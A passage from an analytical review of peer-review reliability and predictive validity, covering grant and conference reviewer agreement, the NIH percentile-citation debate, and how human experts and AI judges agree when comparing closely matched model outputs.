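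Several findings fit this account. In more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, pairs of reviewers rarely made the same critical points. They wrote about different parts of the paper and mostly did not contradict each other. Reviewers also agree poorly on individual criteria. At the Australian Research Council, single-reviewer reliability was 0.17 for originality, 0.15 for methodology and 0.16 for scientific merit, slightly below the 0.19 to 0.21 for overall scores.

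The figures for individual criteria count against the popular explanation that reviewers see the same strengths and weaknesses but weight them differently. If that were the main cause, reviewers would agree much better on each criterion than on the total. But low agreement on originality could result from reviewers having different ideas of originality or from carelessness, so it cannot distinguish Lee's account from random error, and Lee does not claim that it can. In the 2012 paper, Lee leaves open how much of the disagreement is reasonable, and grants that even reasonable disagreement makes an applicant's result depend on who reviews the work.

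Differences of standard could also explain why agreement is lower at the top. Lee suggests in passing that some submissions may not be significant, sound or novel in any respect, which would make it easier to agree on rejecting them. A good paper can be good in several ways, and reviewers may notice different ones. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 experiments, Boudreau (2026) makes a related argument about specialization. Reviewers in well-established areas share training and conventions. Near the frontier they have fewer shared reference points, so small differences in background lead them to emphasize different features. This argument is based on how expertise works, not on the experiments' results, but it is consistent with Boudreau's reading of them, which is that peer review filters out unacceptable submissions better than it ranks good ones.

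### Attempts to divide up the disagreement

After removing differences in reviewers' leniency, Cortes and Lawrence attributed half of the remaining variance in the 2014 NeurIPS scores to individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers. They could estimate leniency separately because most reviewers had scored several papers. With leniency included, as in Huang's ICLR estimates, shared quality accounts for 46% of the NeurIPS variance, within Huang's range of 38% to 58%.

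Cortes and Lawrence suggest that a reviewer's particular view of a paper reflects expertise or perspective. Their data cannot confirm this, because no reviewer scored the same paper twice and a lasting opinion therefore looks the same in the model as a momentary lapse. They also suspect that reviewers gave different weights to rigour, clarity, originality and significance when combining them into a single quality score. They propose scoring these separately and letting the committee set the weights.

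The conference asked one separate question, whether a paper might have a major impact. The two committees' answers correlated at 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the quality score. Some of that gap is due to the answer format, since a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a ten-point score. Still, splitting the score into separate questions does not guarantee more agreement on each one.

In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) looked for lasting standards where nearly all the work is good. On the website H1 Connect, invited experts recommend published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. The data contain 239,521 ratings of 193,128 papers by 12,649 judges. Differences in severity between judges accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings, and differences between papers for 18%.

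Ward and colleagues then condensed the tags into six factors and fitted a personal weighting of those factors for each judge. Severity and personal weightings together now accounted for 61% of the variance, and papers and journals for 7%. When they shuffled the factors across ratings, the share due to weightings fell from 49% to 0.6%. The weightings therefore reflect a real pattern in how judges tag and rate, not just the model's flexibility.

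There are reasons to doubt the 61%, though. The same judge supplied both the tags and the rating, so a judge who adds "new finding" mainly to papers that impressed them will appear to value novelty highly, and shuffling does not test for that. By another measure in the same paper, the full model explains only 42% of the variance, which is hard to reconcile with judges alone explaining 61%. Finally, judges choose which papers to recommend, and each paper has only about 1.2 ratings on average, so a judge who recommends only outstanding work can look lenient. When Ward and colleagues kept only papers with at least two judges, each of whom had rated at least two papers, severity mattered less but the share due to weightings barely changed. The study makes it plausible that much of the apparent noise among good papers comes from judges' stable personal standards, but does not establish how much.

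Hesselberg and colleagues approached the question from the other side and asked what makes reviewers disagree more. In the 89,284 reviews that were complete enough to analyse, they measured how far each score was from the application's mean. Apart from the greater disagreement among expert reviewers, they found only small effects:

- In-depth reviews had about 6% less disagreement than ordinary panel reviews.
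- Disagreement fell by about 12% over ten years.
- It was about 13% higher in the humanities than in mathematics and the natural sciences.
- Going from an evenly mixed group of reviewers to an all-male or all-female one reduced it by about 2%.
- The size of the grant and the share of young reviewers made no detectable difference.

Reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in how much scores disagreed, while applications accounted for 24.1% and 55.2% remained unexplained. Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that disagreement depends mostly on the application and on how individual reviewers interpret the criteria for that application, so training or replacing reviewers would achieve little.

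The 3.1% means that few reviewers are habitually further from their colleagues than others are. It does not show that reviewers lack lasting standards, because a reviewer who consistently favours theory and a colleague who consistently favours experiments could each be at an ordinary distance from the mean on every application. Hesselberg and colleagues explain that such differences would end up in the application's share or in the unexplained part. The application's share also results partly from how disagreement is measured. When an application has two reviewers, both are equally far from their mean, so chance alone makes some applications look contentious. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate justified disagreement from unjustified.

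### Telling error from a difference of standard

When reviewers score the same items twice, their lasting differences can be separated from random error. Two different reviewers' scores correlate only because of the quality they both see. One reviewer's two scores also share that person's leniency and pattern noise, so their correlation, the repeat correlation, is higher. The repeat correlation minus the correlation between reviewers is therefore the share of variance due to lasting differences, and 1 minus the repeat correlation is the share due to occasion noise. If the correlation between reviewers is 0.34 and the repeat correlation is 0.80, lasting differences account for 46% of the variance and occasion noise for 20%. If the repeat correlation were only 0.40, the shares would be 6% and 60%, and most disagreement would be random error.

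Karen Schmaling and Stephen Gallo ran such a test in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, and found no earlier report of one for grant reviewers. They asked 83 experienced reviewers to score short summaries of invented proposals and to score them again two weeks later. Each reviewer scored an outstanding proposal with no weaknesses and one of three other versions. One version had a risky approach, one had a risky investigator, and one had both.

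For the outstanding proposal, the correlation between reviewers' first and second overall scores was 0.61. All the reviewers scored the same proposal, so differences in quality did not affect the correlation. About 60% of the variance between reviewers persisted for two weeks. The correlations for the weaker versions were 0.00, 0.53 and 0.62, but only 26 to 30 people scored each version twice, too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

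If the 60% applied to real NIH applications, lasting differences between reviewers would account for about 0.40 of the variance in scores and occasion noise for about 0.26. Having one reviewer reread an application any number of times could then raise reliability from 0.34 to at most 0.46, while adding a second reviewer would raise it to 0.51. The experiment is only a rough guide. Its participants read summaries, so they could not overlook a flaw in the full proposal one week and notice it the next, which probably made them look more consistent. Some may also have remembered their first scores, although the second round used verbal labels instead of numbers to make this harder. AI developers can check whether human preferences are also unstable by showing people some pairs of outputs twice.

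A lasting difference between reviewers may not be legitimate, since a reviewer can consistently misunderstand a certain statistical method. To tell, a funder needs the reviewers' reasons as well as their scores. If a reviewer changes a score after a colleague points out a mistake in a proof, the disagreement was due to error. If both accept the proof and still disagree about whether the result is important, they have different standards. Ordinary panel discussion does not distinguish these cases because, as Hesselberg and colleagues point out, scores can also converge through deference or group pressure. To distinguish them, a funder would have to let reviewers exchange specific objections, rescore in private and record what changed their minds.

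## Whether scores among the best predict later results

Reviewers who disagree can still be useful if their combined scores pick out the work that later does best. NIH records allow the largest test of this, because each funded grant has a percentile and researchers must acknowledge the grant in the papers it paid for. Of two groups that analysed these records, one concluded that peer review works, especially among the best-scored grants, and the other concluded that it hardly works among those grants.

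### Two readings of the NIH data

Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the first analysis, "Big names or big ideas", in *Science* in 2015. It covers 137,215 R01 grants, the main type of NIH research grant, funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years and the citations those papers had received by 2013. They left out rejected applications because a grant itself helps a researcher publish, so a gap between funded and unfunded applicants could come from the money rather than from the reviewers' judgement.

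Lower percentiles are better, and one standard deviation was about 10 percentile points. Before any adjustment, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 18.6% fewer citations. When Li and Agha compared only grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, the figure was 19.6%. They then controlled for the applicant's earlier papers and citations to test whether reviewers had noticed anything that a CV would not show. This lowered the figure to 15.2%. Adding controls for experience, earlier NIH grants, institution, gender and ethnicity lowered it only to 14.8%.

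The link was stronger for the most influential papers. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 16% fewer papers among the 5% most cited of their year, and 22% fewer among the top 0.1%. The link was also strongest among the best scores, which suggests that panels did more than weed out bad proposals. Grants near percentile 0 each produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers than similar grants near the 10th percentile, a difference as large as the average grant's total output of such papers. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. However, scores did not help panels avoid grants that led to rarely cited papers. The economist Pierre Azoulay told The Scientist that "the NIH is doing a pretty good job".

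In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) objected that many of these grants had scores that would no longer win funding. Funding lines seldom go beyond the 20th percentile. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *FY 2024 Funding and Operating Guidelines*, for example, set the line for R01s at the 14th percentile. Fang and colleagues therefore kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Among these, the percentile explained about 1% of the variance in citations, whether the researchers fitted a straight line or a machine-learning model that could follow curves.

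They also split the grants at the median, about 128 citations, and calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half has a better percentile than a randomly chosen one from the less-cited half, counting ties as half. The percentiles had an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

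Only grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than those with worse scores. Fang and colleagues called most applications from the 3rd to the 20th percentile indistinguishable and suggested a lottery among the top 20%.

### Why both can be right

In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each percentile point of improvement in score corresponded to 9.6 more citations on average, so ten points corresponded to about 96 more, or three quarters of the median. The mean is a fairer comparison because the slope describes averages, and 96 is about a third of the mean of 291 in Li and Agha's full sample. A difference this large would matter to a funder that could count on getting it.

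Percentiles predict citations poorly because individual grants vary so much. Among grants with the same percentile, the standard deviation was about 605 citations, partly because a few grants led to enormously cited papers. The standard deviation of the percentiles was 5.6 points, which corresponds to 54 citations at 9.6 citations a point. Percentiles therefore explain 54² ÷ (54² + 605²), or 0.8%, of the variance in citations, as Fang and colleagues found.

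Suppose a funder compares one grant at the 5th percentile with one at the 15th. The expected difference is 96 citations, but the standard deviation of that difference is about 860, so the percentiles are nearly useless for predicting which grant will do better. With 1,000 grants at each percentile, the expected difference in total citations is 96,000 and its standard deviation is about 27,000, so the scores are informative about which group will do better.

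Scores did not explain much more in the full sample. Li and Agha's unadjusted estimate is about 6 citations per point for an average grant. Given the spread of scores and citations they report, the percentile would explain roughly 1% of the variance there as well. The two groups measured a similar relationship and disagree mostly about whether to judge it by its average effect or by how well it predicts one grant's results.

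The finding about the top two percentiles is weaker than it looks. There were about 4,900 grants at each percentile point, so the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of about 12 citations, which is larger than the 9.6 citations associated with one point. Most neighbouring groups would not differ significantly even if citations fell steadily from the 1st percentile to the 20th. The test does show that a one-point difference is too small to matter much, yet an applicant at the 15th percentile goes unfunded when the cutoff is the 14th. But it does not show that the 5th and 15th percentiles are alike, and Li and Agha's curves fall throughout that range.

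Fang and colleagues also give reasons why even the small correlation might overstate what reviewers can see, including the year of the award. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while funding lines became stricter. Newer grants would therefore tend to have both better percentiles and more citations, whatever the reviewers knew. They could not adjust for the year, but Li and Agha did, and their estimate for citations rose slightly. Their estimate for the number of publications fell from 14.6% to 8.8%, so differences between years and fields may matter more for publications.

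The other reason is that grants that scored beyond the line often have reduced budgets. NIH sometimes funds such applications, as it did for 13% of R01s in fiscal years 2003 to 2007, and these grants tend to start late in the year. If they produce less, the smaller budget may be the reason.

### Output per dollar

Michael Lauer and colleagues at NHLBI ran a series of studies in which budgets are central. The first, as Fang and colleagues recount, found no correlation between percentile and either publications or citations in 1,492 grants. *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact* (Kaltman, Evans and colleagues, 2014) then adjusted the citations for field, article type and year, since 50 citations may be a lot in one field and few in another. It still found no association between citations and percentile, although investigators' earlier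 productivity did predict results.

Small samples explain some of these null results but not all. The correlation in Fang and colleagues' data is only about 0.09 (the square root of 0.0078). A study of 400 grants would miss a correlation that small more than half the time, and a study of about that size from another NIH institute also found none. With the 1,492 grants in the cardiovascular study, the chance of missing it is below 10%, so scores may have predicted less well in cardiovascular research than across NIH as a whole.

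The institute's largest study, *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015), did find that grants with better percentiles produced modestly more highly cited articles, with an AUC of 0.52. It covers 6,873 new cardiovascular grants, which led to 62,468 articles, and counts an article as highly cited if it was cited more often than 90% of articles of the same topic, type and year. NIH's funded grants did well as a group, since about 22% of their articles met that standard, more than twice the share expected from average work. But the grants with better percentiles also had bigger budgets, and the number of highly cited articles per million dollars was not associated with the percentile.

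This counts against the view that scores identify the best investments. If a project at the 3rd percentile gets more money than one at the 13th and produces proportionally more, the funder could have bought the same output by funding more projects further down the list. But output per dollar favors small grants if returns diminish as a grant grows, so a well-funded project will look inefficient even when its idea is better. Measuring articles per dollar also treats a field-changing discovery the same as any other article in the top 10%, even though Li and Agha found scores most informative about the rarest successes.

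The link may be stronger outside NIH. Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, followed 227 projects funded from 2,063 applications to one program whose reviews AIBS had organized. Scores correlated moderately with citations, adjusted for the time since funding. But the sample was small compared with the NIH samples, and the program's reviewers may have been unusually good or its applications unusually varied.

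### Citations of conference papers

Rejected conference papers are easier to follow up than rejected grant proposals because they often appear elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence followed up the 2014 NeurIPS submissions seven years later. They compared each paper's average score with the logarithm of its citations, so that a few famous papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

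Some of that contrast comes from the narrower range of scores among accepted papers. If scores follow a normal distribution and an extra point predicts the same increase in citations in both groups, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed correlation was only 0.05, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. The correlation among rejected papers may also be a little too high if those with better scores were later published in more prominent venues and gained readers that way. Reviewers did miss some good work, since the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

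The 2014 reviewers gave two other ratings, and both predicted citations better than the quality score did. Among accepted papers, their yes-or-no rating of impact correlated with citations at 0.16, and their confidence in their own review correlated at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence partly reflects how clearly a paper is written, which would also help it attract readers. In support of this, the two committees' confidence in the same paper correlated at 0.39, so confidence depended partly on the paper and not only on the reviewer. The conference did not intend the quality score to forecast citations, which is why it asked about impact separately.

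Larger samples have since shown that the correlation for accepted papers is small but real. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared average review scores with the logarithm of citations per month. For accepted NeurIPS papers, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.10 in each year from 2021 to 2023. For accepted ICLR papers from 2018 to 2023, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. Even at 0.19, scores explained less than 4% of the variance. The study excluded papers with no citations, which removed some of the failures that a good score should predict. The popularity of a field also affects citations, but when the study compared ICLR 2023 papers within fields, the correlation became stronger in some fields and disappeared in others.

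Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, report a much stronger correlation of 0.43 between review scores and citations among 74 accepted papers from ICLR 2025. With so few papers, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. Even the bottom of that range is above most of the earlier estimates, so the small sample does not fully explain the difference.

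How Huang and Zhou chose the papers probably matters more. They were testing AI reviewers and wanted papers of every standard, so they drew equal numbers from most score levels and took every available paper at the rare extremes. Exceptional papers were therefore much more common in their sample than at the conference. They cite a correlation of 0.17 from an earlier study of ICLR 2020 posters, and doubling the spread of scores would by itself raise that to about 0.33. They also analysed only papers with a formal identifier and at least one citation, and counted only 17 months of citations. The result suggests that reviewers can tell an outstanding accepted paper from an ordinary one. It is weaker evidence about the ordinary ones, which are most of what a conference accepts.

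At the other extreme, Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found no relationship between review scores and disruption, meaning how far a paper redirects later work. The measure uses random walks through the citation network to give each paper two positions, one based on the work it drew on and one based on the work that followed. A paper counts as disruptive if the two are far apart. Among 8,586 accepted ICLR papers, the correlation between average score and disruption was −0.003. Accepted and rejected papers were also equally disruptive on average.

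The sample is large enough to rule out a correlation of more than about 0.02 with this measure, but the measure uses only citations between ICLR submissions, so it misses influence elsewhere. The most recent papers have also had little time to influence anyone. Some celebrated papers rank low because later work stayed close to what they had built on. One best-paper award winner was at the 26th percentile. Huang suggests that a conference may select for rigour and immediate contribution, which do not necessarily go with changing a field's direction.

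### What lowers the correlations

Three things make scores look less predictive than they are. Selection narrows the range of quality, which lowers the measured correlation between scores and outcomes just as it lowers measured reliability. The outcomes are also noisy, and nobody observes what most rejected projects would have achieved.

Citations measure a project's impact imperfectly. A good paper may get few citations because it appeared just after a rival's or because few people work in its field. Citations can also be undercounted. Of the 1,987 NIH grants with a percentile of 0, 17% had no citations. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that an outstanding score does not guarantee success, but some of those researchers may have failed to acknowledge the grant or published after the five-year window.

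Noise in either measurement weakens the correlation between them, which is called attenuation:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(R_score × R_outcome)

R_score is the reliability of the score, and R_outcome is the share of variance in the outcome that reflects real impact. The underlying correlation is between true quality and real impact.

Among accepted ICLR papers, scores correlate with citations at about 0.15. Huang and Zhou estimate that the average of about four ICLR reviewers has a reliability of 0.66 across all submissions. If the conference accepts the top 30% by that average, R_score is about 0.34 among the accepted papers under the normal model used earlier. There is no good estimate of R_outcome for citations, so suppose it is 0.5. The square root of 0.34 × 0.5 is 0.41, and dividing 0.15 by 0.41 gives an underlying correlation of about 0.36. True quality would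 then explain about 13% of the variance in real impact, compared with the 2% that scores explain in citations.

The 0.36 is the correlation perfect reviewers could achieve. To judge a conference's actual scores, we should correct only for noise in the outcome, which isn't the reviewers' fault. That gives 0.15 ÷ √0.5, or about 0.21. The same correction changes the NIH figures little. If half the variance in citations were noise, the share of variance that scores explain among the top 20% of grants would rise only from 0.8% to 1.6%.

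Missing outcomes are harder to correct for, because no formula can recover them. A panel's scores could correlate well with results among the projects it funded even if it had rejected every future breakthrough. Li and Agha think this unlikely at NIH, because grants with better scores tended to produce more influential work throughout the usual funded range. The exception was the roughly 1% of grants with percentiles worse than 50, among which worse scores were associated with more citations. Staff must have had special reasons to fund them, and had apparently spotted promise that the panels missed. But because these grants were picked so selectively, we can learn little from them about the other applications with such scores.

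The US economic stimulus of 2009 gave a better view of work below the funding line, because NIH used part of the money for applications that had scored well but missed the line, 3,869 in fiscal 2009 and 628 in fiscal 2010. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared these projects with regular grants. Publications from the stimulus projects had 13.8% less impact per dollar and were 2.2 percentage points less likely to be among the 5% most cited, but the projects were no more likely to produce nothing. Projects above the line were therefore somewhat better, on average, than those below it.

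But the difference almost disappeared once Park and colleagues controlled for features that anyone could look up without reading the proposal, such as team size, recent grant money and the institution's record of winning grants. In Li and Agha's data, about three quarters of the link remained after controlling for the applicant's record. The two studies used different controls, and a large team may be part of what makes a project good, so controlling for team size may remove some real differences in quality. Among NHLBI's R01s alone, stimulus grants had about the same median citation impact per million dollars as regular ones (2.15 and 2.03). The stimulus grants were smaller and shorter, so comparing total output would have made them look less productive than they were.

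### What may inflate them

Reliability limits how well scores can predict later results, so the NIH results are evidence that reliability among the best applications is not zero, unless something other than the quality of the proposals links scores to citations.

Prestige could link scores to citations, because a famous applicant may receive a better score for the same proposal and more citations for the same paper. Li and Agha's controls for publication record reduced the link by about a quarter, and adding controls for institution and career stage hardly changed it. This suggests that prestige is not the main explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a publication count can't capture everything that reviewers and readers know about a scientist's reputation. The controls may also have removed some of the link that came from reviewers' real insight, because good researchers tend to have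 good records.

Fashion could have a similar effect on conference papers. Relative to how disruptive the papers turned out to be, ICLR reviewers gave high scores to papers on text-to-video generation and vision transformers and low scores to papers on quantum machine learning. If popular topics also attract more citations, scores will correlate with citations for reasons that have little to do with each paper's merit.

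An award can also help produce the results that the score predicted. Li and Agha partly avoided this problem by comparing only funded grants, but at NHLBI, grants with better percentiles still tended to have larger budgets, which pay for more research. At conferences, the best-scoring papers are more likely to be chosen for talks, and the extra attention may bring citations. A funder would have to give projects with different scores equal funding for equal periods to measure how much of the link between scores and results comes from the reviewers' insight.

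## Human and AI judgements of closely matched model outputs

Developers who sample several answers from one model usually have to choose among similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 language models and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while responses from one model to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers with similar meanings can still differ in quality, but the developer probably sees a narrower range of quality than a funder does in a full round of applications.

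As in peer review, judges, whether people or models, agree well on answers that are far apart in quality and poorly on answers that are close. Some of this drop in agreement again comes from how researchers selected the close cases.

### Expert agreement on professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts in 44 occupations to compare unlabelled work by models and by human professionals for *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks that typically take a professional several hours. Two experts' agreement counted as 100% if they gave the same verdict, 0% if they gave opposite verdicts, and 50% if only one called a tie. Agreement averaged 70.8%.

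Grant reviewers would agree somewhat less often. If two NIH reviewers' scores correlate at 0.34 and are normally distributed, the reviewers put a random pair of applications in the same order about 61% of the time. Agreement of 71% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61. Part of the experts' advantage comes from comparing outputs directly, which removes differences in leniency. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored add-on skills for medical research agents one at a time, and single-rater reliability was only 0.30 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.49), about the same as for grant applications.

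GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The gap in accuracy is larger than the gap in agreement, because the experts' own mistakes hide part of it. If every pair is equally hard, errors are independent and nobody calls a tie, these rates imply that each expert picks the better work about 82% of the time and the grader about 74%.

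Agreement was highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weaker work is easier to tell apart from a professional's and that experts are less likely to prefer it. The second reason raises agreement by chance, as it did for unfundable grant applications. If experts preferred the human's work 80% of the time, two people guessing in that proportion would agree on 68% of pairs, compared with about 50% for an evenly matched model. Agreement would therefore drop somewhat from weak models to strong ones even if experts judged both equally well.

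Experts may also have more to disagree about when models are strong. Among the models tested in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy. An expert's verdict may therefore depend on which of these the expert values more.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval tasks, reports that three small AI judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons. This is slightly higher than the experts' agreement rate, even though the measure was stricter and gave no half credit for ties. But the judges may agree because they share a preference, such as for longer documents.

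### Agreement as the gap narrows

Jiang and colleagues collected enough human judgements to look at close answers separately: 25 ratings of each of 750 responses, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. They compared the average human judgement with scores from reward models, AI judges and language models. A language model's score was the probability it assigned to the text. The scores correlated less with human judgement when responses were similar in quality and when annotators disagreed.

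To find responses of similar quality, Jiang and colleagues removed those with unusually high or low ratings. For pairs, they kept those that most annotators had called similar. Both steps restrict the range of quality, which by itself lowers correlations. If a reward model's scores correlate at 0.60 with true quality overall, they will correlate at only about 0.35 in a subset with a quarter of the variance.

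Selecting for disagreement has a similar effect. A response can average close to 1 or 5 only if most annotators agree about it, so the most disputed responses tend to cluster in the middle of the scale. The smallest subset, the most disputed 2%, also contains only 15 responses. The results therefore don't show that reward models make larger errors on close answers, but they do support Jiang and colleagues' practical concern that a reward model gives different scores to responses that people rate equally on average, and that training then favours one over the other.

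*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) examines how well AI judges perform at different levels of human agreement. For its dataset, UPHELD, professional scriptwriters wrote conversations and language models proposed alternative next turns. Five annotators rated each proposed turn. The table shows how often the annotators and an AI judge matched the most common human score, grouped by how many of the five annotators gave that score.

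| Annotators who gave the most common score | Human annotators | AI judge on a 1–5 scale | AI judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 47% | 34% | 76% |
| Three or four of five | 69% | 38% | 80% |
| All five | 100% | 63% | 93% |

The judge does best where people are unanimous, partly because the target is clearer there. When only two of five people gave the most common score, another five might well have produced a different one. Annotators matched the most common score on these turns just 47% of the time, even though their own votes helped decide it. The judge on the five-point scale was 13 percentage points behind them on these turns and 37 points behind on the unanimous ones, so by that comparison it falls furthest short of people where they find the answer obvious. The yes-or-no judge scores higher throughout, partly because a guess is more likely to be right with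 two options than with five.

In a pilot study, Subasic and colleagues also asked annotators which of two replies was more reasonable. Annotators struggled to rank reasonable replies consistently, so the final version asked only whether a reply was reasonable. Meta had reported a similar pattern in 2023, when it found that its reward models for Llama 2 were most accurate on pairs where annotators had a strong preference.

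Irrelevant influences also matter more when answers are close. AI judges can favour whichever answer they see first. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, who use an AI judge to compare mathematical proofs, allow for this by adding a constant, γ, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(first preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(gap + γ))

If γ is 0.3, the judge prefers the first of two equally good proofs 57% of the time. If one proof is better by 3 units, the judge prefers it 96% of the time when it comes first and 94% when it comes second. Order barely affects clear cases but noticeably affects close ones. This result follows from the formula, which assumes the same bias for every pair, and was not measured on close pairs. Petrov and colleagues randomize the order so that the bias does not favour any model, but a single close verdict still depends partly on position.

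### Rubric scores on strong and weak answers

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of rubric scores used as rewards, separately for strong and weak answers. A rubric score is the weighted share of listed criteria that an answer meets. They focused on strong answers because, according to their theory, errors on these do the most harm in training. On 1,000 prompts, they compared pairs of answers from a strong model, Qwen3-8B, and separate pairs from its weaker base version. The table shows how often each rubric ranked a pair in the same order as a reference judge. The first rubric was based on the prompt alone, and the others added distinctions found by comparing sample answers from a good model or from stronger "great" models.

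| Rubric | Pairs of strong answers | Pairs of weak answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair of great answers | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four diverse pairs of great answers | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Zhang and colleagues count ties as wrong, so a rubric can score below 50% and still do better than a coin toss. Rubrics can produce many ties, because two good answers often meet the same criteria. If 30% of the strong pairs tied, random guessing on the rest would score 35%, and a result of 40.3% would mean that the rubric was right on 58% of the pairs it separated. Breaking the ties by coin toss would bring the total to about 55%. Unless the first rubric was worse than guessing on the pairs it separated, at least 19% of the strong pairs must have tied.

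The improvement from 40.3% to 49.2% is also hard to interpret without the number of ties. If refining the rubric cut ties from 30% to 15%, and the rubric was right on 58% of the remaining pairs both before and after, the reported accuracy would rise to 49%. The refined rubric would then separate more excellent answers, which is useful, but it would not rank the ones it separated any more accurately.

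GPT-4.1 was the reference judge and also wrote the rubrics. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, marked the answers against the rubrics' criteria. Zhang and colleagues used the same model as author and judge so that differences in preference between the two would not affect the results. The table therefore measures agreement with GPT-4.1, and people might prefer different answers. If GPT-4.1 would sometimes reverse its verdict on a close pair, no rubric could consistently match its verdicts on that pair.

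The strong answers were probably also more alike than the weak ones, since a base model's output tends to be more erratic. It is therefore unclear whether rubrics work poorly on excellent answers or simply on small differences. To find out, researchers would have to compare pairs of strong answers with pairs of weak answers that have equal gaps in quality.

### Correctness, elegance and importance

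Agreement can be almost perfect when a question has a definite answer. For *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts checked specific requirements, such as whether a computed value fell within a stated tolerance. By the same measure as in GDPval, the experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, and an automated rater agreed with them 96.2% of the time.

Somebody has to choose the requirements in a rubric, and experts can disagree about what a good answer should contain even when they agree on whether an answer meets each requirement. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts wrote their own rubrics for business case questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and two experts' rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 items.

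In mathematics, a proof is either valid or not, and Petrov and colleagues compare the quality of proofs only when both are correct. Without this rule, weaker models score well because their wrong proofs often look simple and elegant. Establishing correctness still takes some judgement if the proof is in ordinary prose. On 200 solutions, checking only the final answer agreed with a stronger model's verdict on the full proof 73.0% of the time. Adding a check for completeness raised agreement to 91.5%. In most of the remaining errors, the check had accepted a proof with a missing step. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a formal proof mechanically, but the result doesn't show which of two valid proofs is better.

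Three of the researchers and an outside annotator with experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad compared pairs of correct proofs. Two people judged each of 62 pairs on five qualities, and if only one of them called a tie, that counted as half an agreement. They agreed 85% of the time on insight and on ease of computation, 83% on elegance and 81% on conceptual simplicity, but only 58% on conciseness.

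Conciseness came last, which is surprising because it sounds like the easiest of the five to measure. One disputed pair shows what went wrong. Both proofs found every whole number k for which 2k³ has exactly 2k divisors. One restated the problem and gave the same quantity three different names, while the other surrounded short steps with filler sentences. The two annotators disagreed about which proof was more verbose because they had noticed different kinds of padding and had no rule for weighing one against the other.

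The researchers may have agreed on elegance partly because they had similar tastes. They knew one another and had discussed the project, and they agreed with each other 89% of the time. The outside annotator agreed with them only 73% of the time, but that difference could be chance, because the outside comparison covered just 22 pairs. Even complete agreement on elegance would differ from agreement on correctness, because no one could prove a dissenting judge wrong.

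Evaluators also have difficulty agreeing on importance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged human and AI reviewers' comments on papers from Nature-family journals. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a comment was correct, but only 60% of the time on its significance, rated on three levels. However, they considered most comments correct, so chance alone would produce about 80% agreement on correctness, compared with 42% on significance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance.

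Agreement between experts also depended on who wrote the comments. For AI comments, kappa was 0.47 for correctness and 0.22 for significance. For human comments, it was lower for correctness (0.12) than for significance (0.34). Kappa is unstable when nearly all judgements fall into one category. An alternative measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance across all comments. Experts probably agree more about correctness than about significance, but the raw percentages exaggerate the difference.

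### Whether annotators have a preference to report

An annotator who picks one answer may have no real preference for it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common in the human feedback used to train models. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but must answer anyway.
- A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot, so a change of wording or context can reverse it.
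- A measurement artefact results from a confusing task or careless reading.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

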